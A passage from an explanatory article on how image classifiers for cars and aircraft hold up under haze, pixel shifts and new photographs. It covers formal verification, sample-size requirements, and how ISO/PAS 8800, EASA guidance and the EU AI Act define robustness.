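Paterson and colleagues trained six networks on German speed-limit signs. The network that was most accurate on clear pictures was less accurate than another once the haze level ε exceeded about 0.7, so a team that expects thick haze might choose a different network. Robustness to tiny changes in individual pixels, the usual subject of mathematical guarantees, poorly predicted robustness to haze. For one sign, two networks had the same threshold for pixel changes, but one kept the correct label up to ε = 0.451 and the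 other only up to 0.225.

For haze, they also used a formal verifier, a program that can prove no wrong label occurs anywhere in a range of ε. In a CIFAR-10 test, it found an error the search had missed. A small network labelled a hazy truck a car at ε = 0.0723, a truck again at 0.18, and a bird at 0.365. The search reported only the bird error because, in halving the range, it never tested values near 0.1. Engstrom and colleagues saw the same pattern with rotation.

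Because the proofs severely limit network size, Paterson and colleagues verified only their smallest networks, which scored 82% and 85% on the signs and less than 50% on CIFAR-10. They could check their best sign classifier, which scored 98.8%, only by testing.

They did not include shifts, but a shift would fit the method. Moving a row of pixels by a fraction ε of a pixel, with simple interpolation, gives

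$$x_i' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_i + \varepsilon\, x_{i-1}$$

This interpolation has the same form as the haze formula, with the neighbouring pixel in place of the haze colour, so a verifier could handle it the same way. It would cover every shift between zero and one pixel, although a real camera does not interpolate exactly like this. The usual guarantees for small changes in pixel values wouldn't help, because a one-pixel shift at a sharp edge can turn a black pixel white.

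The method can't include ImageNet-V2, because that dataset consists of new photographs, which no setting of ε can produce from the original ones. More generally, a list of specific changes leaves out any change that nobody thought to include.

### Why new photographs are harder to include

For a one-pixel shift, an analyst can name the cause, produce as many test cases as needed from stored pictures, and check whether a remedy works. No single named factor separates the old ImageNet pictures from the new ones, and a car cannot measure the best-documented difference, selection frequency.

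An analyst can still set a statistical requirement. Suppose a manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that its network recognises at least 95% of traffic signs. If the network gets 96% right in the test, the manufacturer needs about 1,040 independent pictures. Successive frames of the same sign are not independent, so the pictures must show about that many different signs. Collecting that many examples is practical for stop signs but not for every rare object on every kind of road.

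The requirement must also specify how to choose the pictures. A manufacturer could make the same network pass or fail by changing how strictly it filters them, as the three test sets of Recht and colleagues showed. Choosing frames at random from the car's camera recordings would avoid this, because it would keep the views that people find confusing, which a car can't discard.

Meeting such a requirement limits how often the network fails, but it doesn't fill in the "cause" column of a HAZOP. ISO describes a bottom-up process that starts with failures in the field and groups them into new categories of perturbation. This can turn some unexplained errors into named hazards, as ObjectNet turned suspicions about pose into one. It may not work for all of them, since Mayo and colleagues found that the pictures that take people longest to recognise are atypical in many different ways.

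### Robustness in standards and law

The wording of current standards and laws matters because a manufacturer can meet a robustness requirement while its classifier's labels keep flipping. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), takes its definitions of AI terms from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, unless they conflict with safety terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability to maintain the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", as quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024).

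Taken literally, this definition covers every shift and every new photograph. But if "performance" means average accuracy, which a one-pixel shift hardly affects, a network could count as robust even if the shift changes 5% of its labels. ImageNet-V2 does lower average accuracy, so it clearly falls under the definition. By contrast, the definition of stability in ISO's draft standard includes label changes under a specified shift but not new pictures. The draft covers new pictures separately, as out-of-distribution robustness, which includes familiar kinds of data in different proportions.

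No real network performs equally well under all circumstances, so a team has to narrow the definition. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* recommends stating which circumstances matter and how much robustness is enough. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines robustness under specified circumstances. Its examples for an object detector are sensor noise, sensor drift and deliberate attacks, so a team that copied this list would leave out small shifts.

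ISO/PAS 8800 does not include hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to vehicle-level standards such as ISO 21448. That standard covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the task. This can include classifiers whose predictions flip after a one-pixel shift and classifiers that make errors on ordinary new photographs. Hawkins explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, each refined safety requirement must trace either to a vehicle-level requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause or triggering condition. A requirement about one-pixel shifts can trace to the shift as its triggering condition, but one about new photographs has to trace to one of the vehicle-level items.

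Errors that a team did not foresee can still lead to requirements later. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so its wording may change.

Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, a model is stable if small changes to its input preserve the relation between input and output. Whether a one-pixel shift counts as small depends on how distance is measured, and it would not if distance were based on the largest change to any pixel. New photographs fall under the guidance on generalisation because they are not altered versions of old ones.

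Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness for their intended purpose. It does not mention small shifts or newly collected pictures, so whether a system must be robust to them depends on its purpose and on the standards that fill in the details. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises general definitions of robustness for not specifying which input changes matter and which output should stay the same. Article 15 will not directly settle what robustness must cover for cars and aircraft, which the Act mostly leaves to their own approval laws.
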